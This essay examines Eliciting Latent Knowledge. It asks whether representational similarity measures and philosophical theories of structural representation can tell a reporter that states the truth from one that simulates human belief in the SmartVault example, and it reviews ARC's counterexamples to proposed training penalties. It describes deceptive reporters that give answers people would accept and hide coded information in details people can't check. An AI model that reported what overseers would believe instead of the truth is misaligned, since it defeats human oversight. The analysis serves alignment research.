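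Suppose one neuron is on exactly when the diamond is in the vault, and another is on exactly when a guard thinks it is. We compare them on 50 situations in which the diamond is safe, 50 obvious thefts and one hidden theft. For RSA, we count two situations as similar if the neuron is in the same state in both. The neurons differ only on the hidden theft, and their RSA and linear CKA scores are both 0.96. If we include 50 hidden thefts instead of one, RSA falls to 0.10 and CKA to 0.25. The neurons are the same in both tests, but with a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.5 they would count as a match in the first test and not in the second.

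*Interchange-intervention accuracy* measures how a network uses its states. The researcher proposes a causal model of how the network reaches its answers and matches each of the model's variables to some part of the network. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the state of the part matched to one variable from one run into the other, and complete that run. The accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

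In the vault, the causal model might be that the answer depends on whether the diamond is there. If we copy the matching part from a run in which the diamond is gone into a run in which it is safe, the answer should change to "no". In a human simulator, the matching part would contain the guard's belief about the diamond. The swap therefore gives the predicted answer whenever the guard is right about the situation we copied from. If 1 per cent of those situations are hidden thefts, the accuracy is 99 per cent. If none of them are, it is 100 per cent. (All this assumes some limit on how we match variables to the network, because a flexible enough matching can fit almost anything.)

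Causal tests also raise a problem that Demski (2022) describes in *ELK Thought Dump*. In a computer model of a hurricane that runs forward in time, changing the air pressure in one place has much the same effects as in a real hurricane. But a system that reasons from evidence back to causes reverses some of the causal arrows. When a human simulator infers from the picture that the diamond is there, changing its representation of the picture changes its representation of the diamond, although changing a real picture does nothing to a real diamond. Reversed arrows alone don't identify a simulator, because the predictor also infers hidden facts from the first part of the video, so a direct translator's answer can depend on reversed arrows too.

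### Is any cut-off principled?

We can at least give these scores a principled zero point. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeatedly shuffle the inputs to one network so that its states no longer line up with the other's, recomputing the score each time. They set zero at a level that unrelated networks would exceed no more than 5 per cent of the time, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1.

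They use this correction to re-examine the claim that as networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45. For a measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Wider and deeper networks tend to get higher CKA scores by chance, which accounts for much of the original trend.

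This zero means no relationship. Human beliefs are closely related to the world, so the guard's neuron would score well above zero on the 101 situations above. Gröger and colleagues also note that similarity has "no ground-truth scale", so there is no comparable score at which a resemblance becomes close enough.

The answer also depends on which relations we count and how strictly we count them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, join up each network's states with the shortest set of links that connects them all, and calculate the share of links that two networks have in common. This is close to our count of shared arrows. They can also require each link to have a similar length in both networks. A shared link with lengths d₁ and d₂ then counts for

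exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. If one length is 20 per cent greater than the other, the link counts for 0.83 when τ is 1, but for only about a hundred-millionth when τ is 0.01. You and colleagues use both settings. When they count links alone, vision and language models generally agree more as they become more capable, but this trend flattens as they make the length requirement stricter.

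Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, found no threshold for a good score that held across measures and datasets. They took recordings from the brains of monkeys performing tasks and gradually altered random data to make it more similar to the recordings. As the data changed, they checked how well a simple decoder could recover information about the task from it. For a measure called angular Procrustes similarity, a score a little above 0.5 could be good enough on one dataset, while another required more than 0.8. On the second dataset, the altered data could reach almost the maximum score on another measure, CKA, and still contain less information about the task than the recordings did.

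They trace the problem with CKA to its emphasis on whatever varies most. Suppose a network has two independent features, one for the robber and one for the diamond, and the diamond feature's standard deviation is a tenth of the robber feature's. Comparing this network with one that has only the robber feature gives a linear CKA score of 0.99995. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that different ways of estimating CKA from the same data can also give very different scores.

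In principle, we could set a more relevant zero for the score by shuffling the facts about the vault only among situations that look the same to the observer. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind when samples come in groups. A human simulator's states depend only on what the observer would see, so its score would typically stay about the same after the shuffle. A direct translator's score would fall, because its states also depend on differences the observer can't see. The resulting cut-off would be principled, but it would measure whether the states depend on hidden facts, so two reporters with equally world-like models could fall on opposite sides of it.

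### Is directness a matter of degree?

If directness comes in degrees, the lack of a cut-off may not be a defect. Demski suggests that a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event happens, and proposes measuring this by correlation. A reporter could then be more direct about some matters than others, and a score would be the natural way to describe how direct it is.

We can apply this standard to the strange-correlations example. When X is present, the simulator gives tampering about a 50 per cent chance if the diamond looks safe and no chance otherwise. Nearly every safe-looking diamond in these cases results from tampering, so the simulator's answer has a correlation of 0.99 with tampering. On each video, the simulator gives the diamond being safe the same probability as tampering, but this answer has a correlation of only 0.10 with the diamond's actual safety.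 By this standard, the simulator's statements about the diamond are mostly about tampering. Demski acknowledges that the account associates a statement with a cloud of probabilities instead of giving it a specific meaning.

The figure of 0.99 also shows that tracking can be nearly perfect without directness. The simulator reaches it without using the predictor's conclusion about tampering, except through the video. If tampering were as rare as the person thinks, the correlation would drop to 0.71, although the simulator would work in exactly the same way. We can use correlation to judge how far to trust an answer in a given range of cases, but not to judge directness, which concerns where the answer comes from.

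Another view is that, on any one question, a reporter either uses the predictor's conclusion or doesn't, and resemblance is only evidence about which. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to weigh such evidence. Their hypothesis is that the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the corresponding parts of the two models. Given some explanation of why the reporter's answers fit together, they ask how much more likely we would be to find it if the hypothesis were true than if the reporter were random. We should accept the hypothesis if this ratio outweighs its initial improbability. They call the approach promising but vague.

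The same arithmetic applies to a resemblance score. Suppose that 95 per cent of direct translators, 90 per cent of human simulators and one in 10,000 random reporters score above 99 per cent. A score that high is then 9,500 times as likely from a translator as from a random reporter, but only 1.06 times as likely from a translator as from a human simulator. Someone who began with even odds between translator and simulator should now put the probability of a translator at 51 per cent. If most translators instead answer a single question with a single variable, so that only 20 per cent of them score that high, the same score is 4.5 times as likely from a simulator as from a translator.

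These percentages are invented, but they show that setting a useful cut-off would require knowing how scores are distributed among translators and among simulators. To learn that, we would need a collection of reporters whose type we already know. We could then choose a cut-off according to how bad each kind of mistake would be, which seems the soundest way to use an overall score. Even a very high score can be almost useless if simulators achieve it nearly as often as translators do.

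A more promising option is to score only the relations that decide the question. In the vault, that relation is the arrow from X to tampering. The predictor's net has this arrow and the human net doesn't, so the predictor's net scores one out of one and the human net scores zero, however many other arrows the two nets share. Henckel and colleagues' distance allows this, since users can restrict it to the pairs of variables they care about.

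Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) offer a similar option for networks in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They consider simple decoders that try to recover a fact from each network by taking a weighted sum of its neurons' activities. They prove that linear CKA is a normalised average, over many possible facts, of how well the two networks' best decoders agree. If each network has 100 independent features of equal strength and 99 of them are the same, linear CKA is 0.99, whichever feature differs. Their score for a single fact is zero if that fact is the feature the second network lacks. They also give a score for the worst case over all possible facts, but it is zero or lower whenever one network carries no information about some fact, so it would fail any direct translator that left something out.

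Local scoring distinguishes the two reporters only if we know which relation to check and whether it holds. The person in the example has no reason to single out X. Demski suggests allowing for human uncertainty by averaging the mismatch penalty over several causal models, weighted by how probable people think each one is. Suppose people give a 10 per cent chance to an arrow from X to tampering. A reporter whose account includes the arrow then gets an average penalty of 0.9, and one whose account leaves it out gets 0.1. The simulator leaves it out and so scores better, even though the predictor's model is more accurate on this point. We could look for the arrow in the predictor's model instead, but we would first have to work out which of its variables represents tampering, which is the translation problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

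## Does resemblance settle which of the two a state is about?

To find tampering in the predictor's model, we would have to know which of its states is about tampering. One family of philosophical theories holds that a state in a brain or a machine is about something partly because it belongs to a set of states that shares the structure of that thing. If shared structure were enough, we could work out whether the state behind a reporter's answer is about the diamond or about what the guard thinks. But defenders of these theories rarely believe that it is enough, and they disagree about what to add.

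### What the structural theories add to resemblance

Chris Swoyer (1991) emphasised that we can reason with a stand-in, as when we measure a distance on a map to learn a distance on the ground. Robert Cummins (1996) distinguished what a representation depicts, which depends on its structure, from its *target*, which is whatever it is supposed to depict on a given occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) added that the system has to interpret its own states. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require the resemblance to be causally relevant to success, so a less accurate map should make its user get lost more often.

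Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the best-known example, the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of how rats plan routes, the network uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal while the rat is standing still. If the connections didn't match the layout, the rat would set off in the wrong direction.

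Use is central to the theory in Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. On this theory, a resemblance helps determine what a state is about only if it is an *exploitable correspondence*, one that the system uses and that explains its success at a task.

Cummins's distinction shows why a human simulator is a hard case. When the transistor fault corrupts the camera's memory, the nested human model represents the diamond as safe. This representation is an error if its target is the vault and correct if its target is the guard's opinion, though the nested model has the same structure in both cases.

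### With relations freely chosen, anything has the structure

Williams traces the worry that structure is too easy to find back at least to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if we can choose any relations we like, we can find any given structure in any collection with enough members. Knowing only that the world has a certain structure would therefore tell us little more than how many things it contains.

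We can check this with the predictor's net from the strange-correlations example, which has four variables and three arrows. We match a coin, a key, a pen and a ticket, in that order, to feature X, tampering, how the diamond looks and whether it is safe. We then define a relation that holds only from the coin to the key, from the key to the pen and from the ticket to the pen. The match preserves every arrow, so the four objects share the structure of the vault.

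Any reporter with enough internal states would pass this test. The only reporters to fail would be those with too few states, such as the direct translator that answers a single question with a single variable.

We can answer Newman's objection by counting only relations that are really there, such as one state's causing a change in another. The key doesn't change when we move the coin, so the pocket fails this test. But the test doesn't settle what the nested human model is about, because that model's states do influence one another, and the pattern of influence matches both the guard's net and much of the vault.

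### Any algorithm in almost any network

Even real causal relations are easy to match if we can describe a network's states however we like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for *causal abstraction*, the theory behind the swapping test used earlier to score networks. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping links the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

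Before making the match, researchers usually re-describe each layer of the network, for example by rotating the axes along which they measure its activity. Sutter and colleagues ask what happens if the re-description can be any reversible function. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as strings of text can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
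3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right outputs for the task that the algorithm solves.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for changes that copy in states from other runs. The second and third suggest why. The input can be recovered from the state it produced, and there is always a state that produces the output the algorithm requires after a swap. A complicated enough mapping can therefore perform the algorithm's computation itself.

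The experiments go further than the theorem. In one task, Sutter and colleagues gave language models a short passage in which two friends find a mango and one gives it to the other. The models had to complete the passage with the name of the friend who receives it. They ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more learned the task. With a flexible mapping, the researchers could match an algorithm for the task to models of every size, and the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. On a simpler yes-or-no task, a small untrained network scored over 80 per cent.

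We can apply the theorem to a reporter by considering only situations in which the guard is right. In these situations, an algorithm that works out whether the diamond is there gives the same outputs as one that works out whether the guard would think so. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, both algorithms are therefore abstractions of the same reporter, whichever kind it is. The second assumption is the most likely to fail, since a human simulator that kept only the predicted video would lose information. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual design for language models, almost surely loses none when its weights are first set at random, if we ignore rounding.

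### Limits on the mapping

One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter and colleagues say their result doesn't arise if the mapping has to be linear. In their experiments, the scores of linear mappings followed the language model's ability much more closely, although some were still higher than the model's accuracy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, likewise defines a network's representations using linear maps of limited size, but notes that several mappings can still link the same two models.

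*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable of the simpler model is. Locating them requires each one to have its own separate block of the network's variables.

The more interesting reply is that a mapping should also work in new cases. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping stopped working when they used different names in training and testing, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a network may implement a great many algorithms in the minimal sense, but argue that only some of these explain what it does, and that a good explanation should usually predict how the network will behave in new situations.

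Their example is a child who looks at two pairs of pictures and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child does this by first judging each pair, the same method should work when we replace the smiling faces in the pictures with arrows. If the child fails with arrows, we should conclude that the internal state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within some narrower range.

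A linear mapping can't by itself separate the translator from the simulator. When the guard is right, "the diamond is there" and "the guard thinks the diamond is there" have the same truth value, so any mapping scores equally well for both. Geiger and colleagues' standard does separate them, because the two descriptions predict different answers about a hidden theft. We can predict all of a simulator's answers about hidden thefts if we describe its state as being about the guard's opinion, but we have to treat them all as mistakes if we describe it as being about the diamond.

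Geiger and colleagues point out that we can call a state mistaken only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description of the network to a more accurate one. Otherwise, every apparent mistake would become part of what the state represents. They suggest that we may have reason to prefer a simpler description, even if it gets a few cases wrong. This would count against an artificial target such as "the diamond, except on Tuesdays". But "what the guard thinks" is an ordinary thing to represent, so simplicity gives us little reason to reject it.

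### The copied map

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a different objection, that resemblance is symmetric and representation isn't. If a portrait resembles a duke, the duke also resembles the portrait, but he doesn't represent it. Any two things also resemble each other in some respect.

A structure-preserving map does have a direction, because one side can leave things out. But the direction depends only on which side has more detail, so it doesn't settle whether the nested human model is about the guard's model or the vault. The nested model leaves out some of what is in the guard's model, which leaves out much of what is in the vault. We can follow the maps from the nested model to the guard's model and on to the vault without finding a reason to stop at either.

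Suppose a surveyor draws a map of a valley, and someone else copies it without visiting the valley. The copy resembles the first map and, through it, the valley. A hiker uses the copy as a map of the valley, while an archivist may want it as a record of the first map. If the surveyor put a bridge in the wrong place, a copy that repeats the mistake misleads the hiker but is still what the archivist wants. If the surveyor made no mistakes, the same copy works for both.

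Resemblance doesn't settle which target the copy is about, even though a good copy is more like the original map than like the valley. Two guards who trained together could have identical beliefs about the vault. Each guard's model would then resemble the other's perfectly and the vault only roughly, yet neither guard's beliefs about the diamond would be about the other guard. Choosing the closer match would also give the wrong answer for the hiker. So even if a nested model matches the human model perfectly, this doesn't show that it is about the human.

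### Is structure different from detection?

A *detector* is a state that occurs when a certain thing is present, as a smoke alarm sounds when there is smoke. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that structural representations differ in kind from detectors. If they are right, a state's structure might provide information about its target that a detector couldn't.

Other philosophers think detectors and structural representations differ only in degree. In a thermometer, for example, each height of the column detects one temperature, but the heights also come in the same order as the temperatures, so the set of heights shares a structure with them. A collection of detectors can have a structure just because the things it detects do. On this view, structural representations have no special advantage in fixing what a state is about.

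The nested human model gives some support to this second view, at least on the question of the target. A neuron for the guard's belief about the diamond matches one for the diamond itself as long as the guard is right. Adding neurons for the robber, the screen and the camera, with all the connections between them, makes the structure richer but leaves the same ambiguity, because the guard's model has that structure too.

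The difference may still matter for other purposes, such as planning a route. But a more map-like reporter isn't necessarily a more direct one. A direct translator with one variable is more direct than the human simulator, even though it is little more than a detector attached to the predictor and the simulator contains a whole map.

### Which correspondence explains success?

Shea's account offers a way to choose between targets, based on what the system does with the resemblance. Williams divides the requirement into two.

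The first is *causal sensitivity*, which requires that the relations between the internal states affect what the system does next. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. By contrast, Williams describes an experiment in which researchers took the change that a language model made in going from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to the model's states for other countries. This often moved the model towards the right capital, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, similarly distinguish decoding information from a network, which shows only that it is there, from altering it to see whether the network relies on it.

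The second requirement, *success relevance*, is that the system's success has to depend on how well its states match this particular target. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

Williams warns about a less obvious kind of irrelevance, in which a network's states may match one structure only because they match a second, which resembles the first. For example, a language model's states for colour words might match the similarities between real colours only because they match people's use of colour words, which follows those similarities. We could likewise say that a human simulator's states match the vault only because they match the guard's beliefs, which match the vault.

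Causal sensitivity doesn't help us decide whether this description is right, since the simulator certainly uses the relations in its nested model. Success relevance could help, but only if we know what counts as success. On the training cases, an answer that matches the guard's belief is also true, so the simulator succeeds by either standard. We can explain its success by the match between its model and the guard's beliefs or, one step further back, by the match between those beliefs and the vault.

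### What do human labels select for?

For Shea, a system's history determines its task, which is whatever outcome helped to create or preserve its behaviour through evolution, the individual's survival or learning from feedback. Frogs still snap at small black things that fly by because many of those things were food. The frog's task is therefore to catch food, and it fails when it swallows a pellet.

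The relevant history for a reporter is its training, and the case for treating human belief as the target begins with how training changes the weights. Suppose a thief takes the diamond in full view and a judge labels the case "gone". The algorithm compares the reporter's answer with the label and adjusts the weights. Changing the label but not the vault would change the adjustment, while putting the diamond back but keeping the label and the reporter's inputs the same would not.

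Williams reasons this way about language models that have learned only to predict the next word. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write. The error about Poland wouldn't affect training, so training can't select against it. The same is true of a vault label that everyone mistakenly believes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the view that language models represent the world but acknowledge a similar reason for doubt. Such models learn to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear, and neither kind of training directly rewards truth.

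The best case for treating the world as the target comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers from a language model and always prefer the more factually accurate one. Further training then makes accurate answers more likely and strengthens internal states *because* they help the model get the facts right, so those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. They can have this function even if the model makes mistakes, just as a heart that beats badly still has the function of pumping blood. Williams agrees that human feedback can give a model tasks that concern the world, because judges mark some answers down for being false.

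The way developers would choose training cases for the SmartVault strengthens this argument. They would include only cases in which they trust the judges. If the diamond had been missing in one of those cases, the judge would have seen this and labelled it missing. If the judge had been unsure, the developers would have left the case out. We could count this filtering as part of the history that shaped the reporter, and then truth did play a part in selecting its answers.

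But the filter works only when someone can recognise that a label might be wrong. A case that fools both the judges and the developers will pass through it, and training will reward the false answer as if it were true. As we saw at the start, the human simulator gets the lower loss on such cases. The frog's history is different, because a pellet doesn't nourish the frog, however much it looks like a fly.

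On balance, the training signal favours human belief as the target, but only slightly if the labels are very clean. If every label is true and would have been true under any change we consider, the training history gives no reason to prefer either target.

### The same history for both reporters

Whatever task training gives a reporter, the direct translator and the human simulator both have it, because both could result from the same training on the same labels. If the task is to match human judgement, the direct translator performs it by finding out what is true. If the task is to tell the truth, the human simulator performs it by working out what people think.

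Williams similarly distinguishes a system's task from how the system carries it out. A language model whose only task is to predict text might still start from the real capitals of countries, then adjust its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from a model's training objective that the model only predicts words. It would be equally wrong to infer that a reporter trained on human labels must contain a model of humans.

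Williams proposes finding out which correspondence a system exploits by changing each one separately. We would make the internal states more like the world, then more like the rival structure, and see which change improves performance more. This test requires cases where the two structures differ. For a language model, Australia might be one such case, since people may mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Williams adds that we have to measure performance by the standard that the system's training supports.

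In the vault example, feature X makes tampering much more likely than people realise. When X is present and the diamond looks safe, the human simulator gives about a 50 per cent chance that it is. Suppose we edit its nested model so that X raises the chance of tampering from 1 to 49 per cent, as in the predictor's model. Its answer falls to about 2 per cent. The edit makes the nested model more like the world and less like the guard's model, so the reporter becomes better at telling the truth and worse at matching human judgement. If X never occurs in training, the edit doesn't affect performance in training by either standard.

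Now suppose we edit a direct translator in the opposite direction, so that its answer rises from 2 to 50 per cent. Its answer is now closer to human judgement but less accurate. For both reporters, the world-like setting does better when we measure truth, and the human-like setting does better when we measure agreement with humans. The standard we choose determines the result, so we can't use the result to identify which reporter we have.

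Williams's test is more informative when more computation lies between the states we edit and the answer. A human simulator relies on the predictor to forecast the video, so making the predictor's model of the vault more accurate would improve both the forecast and the simulator's account of what the guard will think. The predictor's match with the world therefore helps explain the simulator's success even at matching human judgement. This shows that the *predictor's* states are about the vault, but that was never in doubt, and it is true of both reporters.

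### Identical reporters with different histories

There is also a reason to doubt that a model's history can give us what we want from the test. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one exactly. They accept that its states would have no content, because nothing has selected them for any function. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to views on which one of two identical models can refer to the world while the other can't. People copy and modify language models all the time, so on such a view some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, just because of how they were made.

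Søgaard's own position gives structure a larger role, but he distinguishes weak reference, where a word or state refers to something in a *representation* of the world, from strong reference, where it refers to the world itself. He argues that similarity of structure is evidence of at least weak reference in language models. A nested human model could easily have weak reference, because the guard's beliefs are a representation of the world.

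Suppose one reporter is trained on human judgments and another on readings from a perfectly reliable scale hidden under the diamond, and by coincidence they end up with identical weights. On a strict historical view, the first reporter's answers might be about human belief and the second's about the diamond. After the transistor theft, both read the same states in the predictor and give the same answer. If that answer is "safe", the historical view lets us call it a correct report of the guard's opinion from the first reporter and a mistake about the diamond from the second. But the diamond is gone in both cases, and the owner needs to know whether either answer used the predictor's information about the transistors.

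## How do the ELK counterexamples use the overlap?

Whether an answer uses the predictor's information depends on which kind of reporter the training produces, and ARC's researchers looked for ways to make training produce a direct translator instead of a human simulator. Most of their ideas start from a difference between the two, such as how complicated they are or which of the predictor's states they read. Training then penalises whatever the human simulator is expected to have more of.

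Christiano and colleagues examine these ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a predictor and a person for which the method would produce a bad reporter. The breaker wins if the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer even though the predictor has the information needed for the right one. The case only has to be possible, so a counterexample shows that a method can fail but not how often it would. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a public contest for new methods, received 197 proposals, and grouped most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them.

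In nearly all of these counterexamples, both reporters fit the labels equally well. Sometimes the bad reporter can also satisfy the method's extra requirement because the human model overlaps with the world, and sometimes it can only because the predictor's net is far larger than the human's. One way to check is to imagine a predictor whose net is about as small as a person's. If the bad reporter would then lose, the counterexample depends on the difference in size.

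### Better inference in the human net

One proposal from Christiano and colleagues is to take the labels from a person who has operated the vault and tried to fool the people watching. In the earlier example, the operator who exploited vulnerability number 9 would label the case as tampering. A reporter that copies the observers' beliefs would get this case wrong, so training should favour the translator. The proposal assumes that a human simulator predicts only what the observers would believe.

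But the operator's plan still contains only ideas from the human net. A reporter could search that same net more thoroughly than any observer, checking for signs of all hundred vulnerabilities until it finds number 9. Perfect inference in the human net would take far too long, so the counterexample uses a reporter that does the best inference it can.

No label exposes this reporter. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal despite the operator's attack. It must have inferred that the attack would succeed, so a reporter that searches the human net equally well should also find the vulnerability. If the predictor misses the attack, the translator has no attack to report and gets the label wrong too. Christiano and colleagues note some subtleties in this argument, mainly about how hard inference in the human net might be.

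This case shows the role of the overlap most clearly. The human net describes any attack that a person can devise on purpose, so the better-inference reporter can match the translator on every labelled case. It misses the attack through the transistors because the human net has no variable for it. Using a smaller predictor would not change this, as long as it still modelled transistors.

A natural response is to use AI assistants to enlarge the human net, so that people can devise and label more kinds of attack. But the bad reporter then uses the enlarged net. To rule out this reporter, the assistants would have to teach people everything the predictor has learned, using a similar amount of compute. Christiano and colleagues doubt that we can count on this. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less compute than training one that can also explain why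 they fold that way.

Some contest entries proposed training a reporter on the first few of a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter may instead learn to simulate a judge somewhat better than any in the training data, who could still miss some tampering. This judge agrees with the truth on every label, and simulating the judge may also be easier than translating the truth.

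Christiano and colleagues also consider letting people adopt whatever net predicts best, even if they could never have found it themselves. This fails because there is too little shared structure, the opposite of the previous problem. The best net might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, and people could then use it to label only the video.

An analogy from Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* helps explain why agreement on ordinary cases gives little reassurance. The Fermat test for whether a number n is prime takes another number a and checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Primes pass for every a that they don't divide. Carmichael numbers, which are rare, aren't prime but still pass for every a with which they share no factor. There are 168 primes below 1,000 and only one Carmichael number, 561, so the test is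 almost always right on randomly chosen numbers. But suppose we ask an AI for a number between 100 and 1,000 that is divisible by 11 and passes for every a with which it shares no factor. The only number it can find is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. The SmartVault's search for plans that look good can likewise find the rare cases in which human judgement differs from the truth.

### Penalties that fail because the predictor is large

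Overlap matters much less for the two simplest penalties. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complexity, which should favour the translator because it can answer a question without containing the whole human model.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, while the translator's functions can become more complicated as the predictor's net grows. Suppose people think in terms of solid objects and the predictor represents the world as physical fields. To report how many people are in a room, the translator may have to identify atoms from the fields, molecules from the atoms, and bodies from the molecules.

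In the Game of Life example, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object that people have a word for, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator stores how the objects behave, and a rule like "moves diagonally at speed 1" is the same length for a thousand-cell object as for a five-cell glider. Suppose the human rules take 10,000 bits to write down, each cell takes one bit, and people have words for five kinds of object. If each object has 100 cells, the translator needs 500 bits and is much shorter than the simulator. If each has 10,000 cells, the translator needs 50,000 bits and is longer. The human rules can describe the objects equally well in both cases.

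The simulator may be even easier to build if the predictor already contains a model of people, which it would need to forecast what they do, because the reporter could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because the reporter could build its own human model even if it were prevented from reusing the predictor's.

Penalising computation time runs into a similar problem. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables and the translator has to look at most of them to answer a question, a human simulator that runs inference in the human net could be quicker. But this counterexample assumes that the inference needed for the training cases is fairly easy, because inference can be extremely slow and the translator may be able to reuse inference that the predictor has already done.

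Developers might therefore add cases that are hard to work out from the video but easy for anyone who knows what happened. An encrypted message would be hard enough, but the predictor probably couldn't read it either, so the translator would fail too. Christiano and colleagues think this approach offers much more hope than the earlier ones, and they can't rule out a clever set of training cases that gives the translator a lasting advantage. Choosing only cases that people can judge with confidence probably works against this approach, because people tend to be confident when the inference is easy.

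Both of these counterexamples depend on the predictor being much larger than the human net. If the two were about the same size, the translator would probably be simpler and faster, and the penalties would favour it however closely the human net matched the world. The reporters must give the same answers in training, but they needn't share any structure, since a lookup table of the guard's answers would fit the labels just as well. Overlap between the human model and the world is therefore not what makes ELK hard in general.

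Christiano and colleagues propose another penalty, on reporters that work with many predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether the diamond is there by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense with a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. The counterexample is a simulator that contains a description of the right predictor and gives nonsense answers when attached to any other.

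This description adds little to the penalty if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor can be simple to describe and still have an enormous net, as when the same few physical laws apply to every atom. The counterexample doesn't rely on shared structure between the human model and the world. It isn't conclusive, because a good predictor also needs information about how things are initially arranged, including what people are like, and that takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but say the question isn't completely settled.

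One contest proposal avoids comparing whole reporters. Developers train a series of gradually more complex predictors and penalise only the change from each reporter to the next. The first predictor might be so simple that translation is the simplest way to answer, and small updates should then be enough to keep the reporter honest. The Alignment Research Center responds with a predictor that begins to use a second way of predicting, such as reasoning about gliders as well as cells, and averages the two forecasts. Even if the new method has very little weight at first, the translator needs a whole new dictionary for it, and adding a human simulator for that part may be a smaller change. This counterexample also depends on size, and the reporter would probably end up translating some of the predictor's knowledge and simulating a person for the rest.

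Four other families from the contest also fail for reasons that have little to do with shared structure.

| Proposal | Assumed difference | Counterexample | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Only a translator answers differently in situations that look the same | A simulator uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and picks one of the explanations a person would consider possible | Simulation being much cheaper than translation |
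| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | A translator's answers contain more useful information | Answers carry a code in details that people can't check | Spare room in the answers |
| Give the reporter a random part of the predictor's state | Some parts are enough for translation but not for simulation | A simulator needs so few states that any part sufficient for translation is sufficient for simulation too | How many states each reporter needs |
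| Let the predictor pass work to an AI that reasons with the human model | The predictor gets useful work back only if it describes the situation honestly | The predictor describes an invented situation that makes the AI do some unrelated calculation | Other uses for the AI's computing power |

The random-number counterexample also bears on how we should measure directness. The reporter's answers depend on states an observer can't see, but not on the facts those states represent. For example, if a person would think tampering and a real defence equally likely, the reporter's answer might depend on whether some unrelated number in the predictor is odd or even.

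### Stopping as soon as either answer is settled

Overlap matters again when training penalises a reporter for reading states that the predictor computes late. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that works through events in order and produces the video last. A translator can report whether the diamond is in the vault at noon using only what the predictor has computed up to noon, but a human simulator needs the whole video, because a fake screen might rip an hour later and reveal the theft.

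The proposed penalty is the computation needed to produce the states the reporter reads plus the computation the reporter does itself. If the second part were left out, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the predictor's work without being penalized for it.

Under this penalty, a reporter does better the sooner it answers. We want it to look for an argument that the diamond is safe and answer "yes" only when it finds one. A bad reporter looks for an argument that *the diamond is safe or the human will believe it is*. It can finish earlier because either kind of argument ends the search. On any training case where people are right, either kind also leads to the correct label.

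Suppose a fault makes the camera repeat an old picture at the end of a training video, and nobody goes near the vault. The judges don't notice the fault and correctly label the diamond safe. The predictor may compute that the picture will look normal long before it has ruled out every way a thief could get in. In that case, the bad reporter gives the same answer as the translator with less computation, so training favours it.

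Later, a skilled robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, it is still unclear whether the robber will take the diamond, but it is already clear that nobody will think it was stolen. The bad reporter stops there and says that the diamond is safe.

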